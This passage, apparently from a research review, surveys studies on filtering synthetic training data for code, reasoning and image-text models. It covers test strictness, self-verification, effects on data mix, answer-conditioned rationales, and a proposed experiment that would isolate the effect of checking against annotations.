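Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, measured how the strictness of checking affects models that write programs. DeepSeek-V3 wrote programming problems, solutions and tests, and a filter kept the solutions that passed the tests. In each experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 of the filtered solutions (41,000 in the table's last comparison) along with other data. The amount of data was the same within each comparison, so the results do not depend on how many solutions a filter removed. The table gives the change in the share of benchmark problems that the trained model solved.

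| Change to the training data | Effect |
|---|---|
| Solutions must pass two tests instead of one | +3 points |
| Solutions must pass three or four tests instead of two | Lower |
| More thorough tests instead of basic ones | +3 points |
| 40% hard and 20% easy problems instead of the reverse | +6 points |
| Solutions that pass instead of solutions that fail, for the same problems | +3 points |

The last row shows that correctness matters when the problems stay the same. Requiring more tests also changed the mix of problems, because the ones another model rated as hard dropped out fastest. The gain from a harder mix was twice the gain from correct solutions, so a filter that removes hard problems can easily hurt training more than it helps.

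The filter also rejected many good solutions. Of 100 that failed the machine-written tests, 49 passed tests that junior programmers wrote. Keeping solutions that passed 60–80% of the tests generally produced better models than requiring them to pass every test. Gureja and colleagues report gains of 2 to 4 points across their experiments with looser thresholds and with language models as judges.

The best threshold depended on the quality of the tests. On a difficult benchmark, requiring solutions to pass 70% of the tests instead of 100% raised the score by about a point when the tests were thorough and lowered it by half a point when they were basic. Basic tests cover so little that a largely wrong solution can still pass most of them.

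Like these tests, image annotations cover only part of what they check. But a caption that contradicts even one of ten annotations teaches the model something false, unless that annotation is wrong. A rule that allows some contradictions is easier to justify for claims where the annotations are often wrong, such as counts in crowded scenes, than for all claims.

Filtering sometimes doesn't help. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a large study of text-only training data for reasoning, compared ways of filtering questions and answers in code, mathematics and science. In all three fields, using no filter worked about as well as the best filter, or better.

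Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, obtained better results from a filter that used no outside information. Qwen3-4B wrote eight solutions to each question and then judged them in three stages. It reconstructed the question from the solution and compared it with the original, then checked the facts and logic, and finally checked whether the whole solution was correct. The pipeline ran each stage five times and kept only solutions that passed every time. The model then trained on these solutions.

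| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME26 (mathematics) | 59.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 60.4% |
| HLE (mixed expert questions) | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 37.5% | 41.9% |

The mean gain in mathematics was 8.4 points. The figure of 16.7 in the paper's abstract is the sum of the gains on the two tests. When the model only labelled each solution as correct or incorrect, again five times, the gain was 4.9 points.

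Training a model on unfiltered code solutions made it worse than before, while training on filtered ones improved it. But a strict filter needs many candidates, because repeated checks could leave too little training data when the model wrote few solutions to each question.

These gains are consistent with the failures of self-correction described earlier, because the model only had to select solutions, not repair them. The model could also work through each solution again, whereas a text-only verifier cannot look at the image.

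### How filtering changes the mix of data

Filters for image text can also favour simple content. The strict rule rejects long descriptions more often than short ones. Suppose half the images are simple, with 5 claims each, and half are crowded, with 20, and the annotations have a 95% chance of covering each claim. By the earlier formula, 77% of correct descriptions pass for simple images, but only 36% for crowded ones. The share of crowded images among those kept falls from 50% to 32%.

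The lenient rule can have the opposite effect, reducing the share of well-annotated images. Suppose two groups each have 500 images, and 20% of the texts in each group are wrong. The annotations could expose 80% of the wrong texts in the first group but only 20% in the second. If the verifier detects 90% of the exposed errors and makes no false rejections, it keeps 428 texts from the first group and 482 from the second. The poorly annotated group is now larger and contains about three quarters of the remaining errors. Simple scenes may still be kept more often under this rule, because missing boxes cause the verifier to reject correct counts more often in crowded scenes.

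Few actual measurements exist. In MedGround, the geometric rules, which use only annotations, barely changed the balance between its sources. A later image-based check removed about half of the remaining bacteria samples but only a tenth of the fetal ultrasound samples. The generator had already received the measurements that the rules test, so checking freely written captions could change the balance far more.

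In *FineVision* (2025), a large open collection of image-text training data, models rated every question and answer from 1 to 5. A text-only model judged formatting and relevance, and a vision-language model judged whether the question needs the image and how well the two match. Simple text-reading tasks depend heavily on the image but scored lower for formatting and relevance than captions and general questions. Applying the same minimum text score to all the data would therefore remove more of these tasks, which could distort the mix.

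One remedy is to filter within categories. Yi and colleagues kept the top 10% for each digit because digits that are easy to generate would otherwise have dominated the training set. A developer could also set quotas by kind of question or number of objects. Filtering this way preserves the mix but lets in weaker samples in the difficult categories, so those categories may need more candidates or better annotations.

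### Experiments with images

Most comparisons with images report small gains from filtering. For VisionFoundry, the gains were 0.3 to 2.6 points on five benchmarks. *Zooming without Zooming v2* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,000 questions about details in images. Its filter hides one relevant region at a time and tests whether a model can still answer the question. It rejects the question if the model succeeds in more than one of these tests. With filtering, average accuracy rose from 51.03% to 52.65%, and scores improved on 10 of 11 benchmarks.

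In *SynthRL* (2025), the model to be trained answers each new question several times, and the pipeline selects questions based on the results. Average accuracy was 57.2% with this filter, 55.8% with no filter, and 55.7% when Gemini 2.0 Flash did the checking instead. According to the paper, Gemini did not help because a different model cannot judge how difficult a question is for the model in training. Both filters select questions for usefulness as well as correctness, so their gains do not measure the effect of removing errors alone.

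Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs*, vary both the generator and the verifier. Their dataset, MedSynVQA, contains multiple-choice questions about figures in medical papers. The generator and the verifier each receive the figure, its caption and the text that refers to it. The table shows the average accuracy of two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on six medical benchmarks after training on 5,000 questions.

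| Generator | Verifier | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | None | 54.72% | 57.33% |
| GLM-4.5V | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.85% | 57.56% |
| GLM-4.5V | GLM-4.5V | 54.59% | 58.08% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GLM-4.5V | 53.93% | 56.42% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | GLM-4.5V | 55.20% | 57.78% |

Filtering with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the verifier added 1.1 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger one, though the larger model did worse on four of the six benchmarks. When GLM-4.5V checked its own questions, the smaller model did slightly worse than without a filter, while the larger one got the best result in the table. The experiment doesn't show whether the verifier should differ from the generator. Differences of about a point may also be due to chance, since the smaller model scored 55.85% after training on 5,000 verified questions but 55.03% after training on 10,000.

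The verifier also rejected few questions for serious faults. Of 23,635 candidates, 732 failed the essential requirements, such as medical validity and agreement with the image. Another 9,816 met those requirements but fell below a high threshold for qualities such as concise wording and plausible wrong options. This second group made up about 93% of the rejected questions, which may explain why filtering made so little difference.

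Shi, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoThought*, filtered geometry problems with diagrams by whether a model's repeated answers agreed. The model wrote new questions about existing diagrams and answered each one eight times, and the pipeline kept the 4,591 questions with eight matching answers. Adding them to 6,243 existing samples raised the accuracy of four models on a geometry benchmark by 1.7 to 5.0 points, although some of this gain may come from having more data. The new questions had no reference answers, so agreement was the only sign that an answer was right, and filtering by agreement tends to favour easy questions.

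A model trained on filtered synthetic data can outperform the original model even if the filter did not help. *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency* (2025) had a vision-language model score its own synthetic data, then added the top 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% or all of it to an existing training set. The trained model outperformed the original in every case, including the one without filtering.

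### Rationales that pass and still do harm

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how training on rationales written backward from a given answer affects a model. The experiment keeps the generator, the text-only problems and the answer check the same, but in one version the generator is also given the answer and asked to reach it. When a strong reasoning model was trained on its own rationales written this way, its accuracy fell sharply, even though every rationale had passed the check.

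Asking the model to argue towards the answer caused the damage, not just including the answer in the prompt. Pipelines such as LLaVA-CoT's, which instructed GPT-4o to make its conclusion match the given answer, may have the same problem. The experiment didn't include images, so the size of the effect on image-text data is unknown.

*S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares expert and synthetic rationales for brain scans. Doctors marked the relevant regions in about 12,000 images, described and graded what they saw, and diagnosed no, mild or moderate dementia. GPT-4.1 generated its own boxes and rationales from the image, the question and the correct diagnosis. The paper describes no filtering of GPT-4.1's output.

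Three medical models diagnosed 8.9 to 13.5 points more accurately when trained on the doctors' rationales than when trained on diagnoses alone. Two general models gained 2.9 to 4.5 points. Le-Duc and colleagues put the advantage of the doctors' rationales over GPT-4.1's at 4 to 5 points. The difference was much larger for locating the relevant regions. On a scale from 0 to 100, one medical model's boxes had an average overlap with the doctors' boxes of 25.3 after training on the doctors' rationales and 4.3 after training on GPT-4.1's.

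These figures imply that training the medical models on GPT-4.1's rationales improved diagnosis by several points over training on diagnoses alone, even though the models learned almost nothing about where to look. A developer who measured only diagnostic accuracy could have concluded that the rationales were good. But the test images came from only nine patients, so differences of a few points may not hold for other people.

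Comparing GPT-4.1's conclusions with the correct diagnoses would have removed little data, because the model already had those diagnoses. Comparing its boxes with the doctors' boxes could have exposed many faulty rationales. Le-Duc and colleagues did not train a model on data filtered this way, so their study shows the value of expert annotations as training data but doesn't test them as a filter.

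### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of checking image text against detailed annotations. Isolating it would require training the same model on equal amounts of the same data, with and without the check. The results of the closest experiments could have other explanations.

For VeriSciQA, two text filters together improved the trained model by 0.6 points with the amount of data held constant. One filter compared each question with its source paragraph and the other removed questions that a model could answer without the figure, but the experiment did not test them separately. *ProSR* finds that filtered rationales train a more accurate model than an equal number of unfiltered ones. The two sets differ in whether the rule about spatial words was applied, and that rule does not use annotations.

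In *HoneyBee*, Bansal, Sachan and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest annotation-only check, which is whether a rationale's final answer matches the reference answer. They had a model write rationales for several existing sets of image questions, then trained models on either all the rationales for each set or only those that passed. Because this filter discards samples, any difference in results could come from having less data or losing hard questions, as well as from removing errors.

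A clearer test would use three training sets of equal size from the same generator: a random sample of its output, a sample that passed the check, and an unchecked sample that matches the second in length, kind of question and number of objects. Comparing the first two would show the full effect of the check, and comparing the last two would show how much of that effect comes from removing errors. People would also need to compare the trained models' descriptions with the images, because the results for S-Chain suggest that final answers can become more accurate while the details remain wrong.
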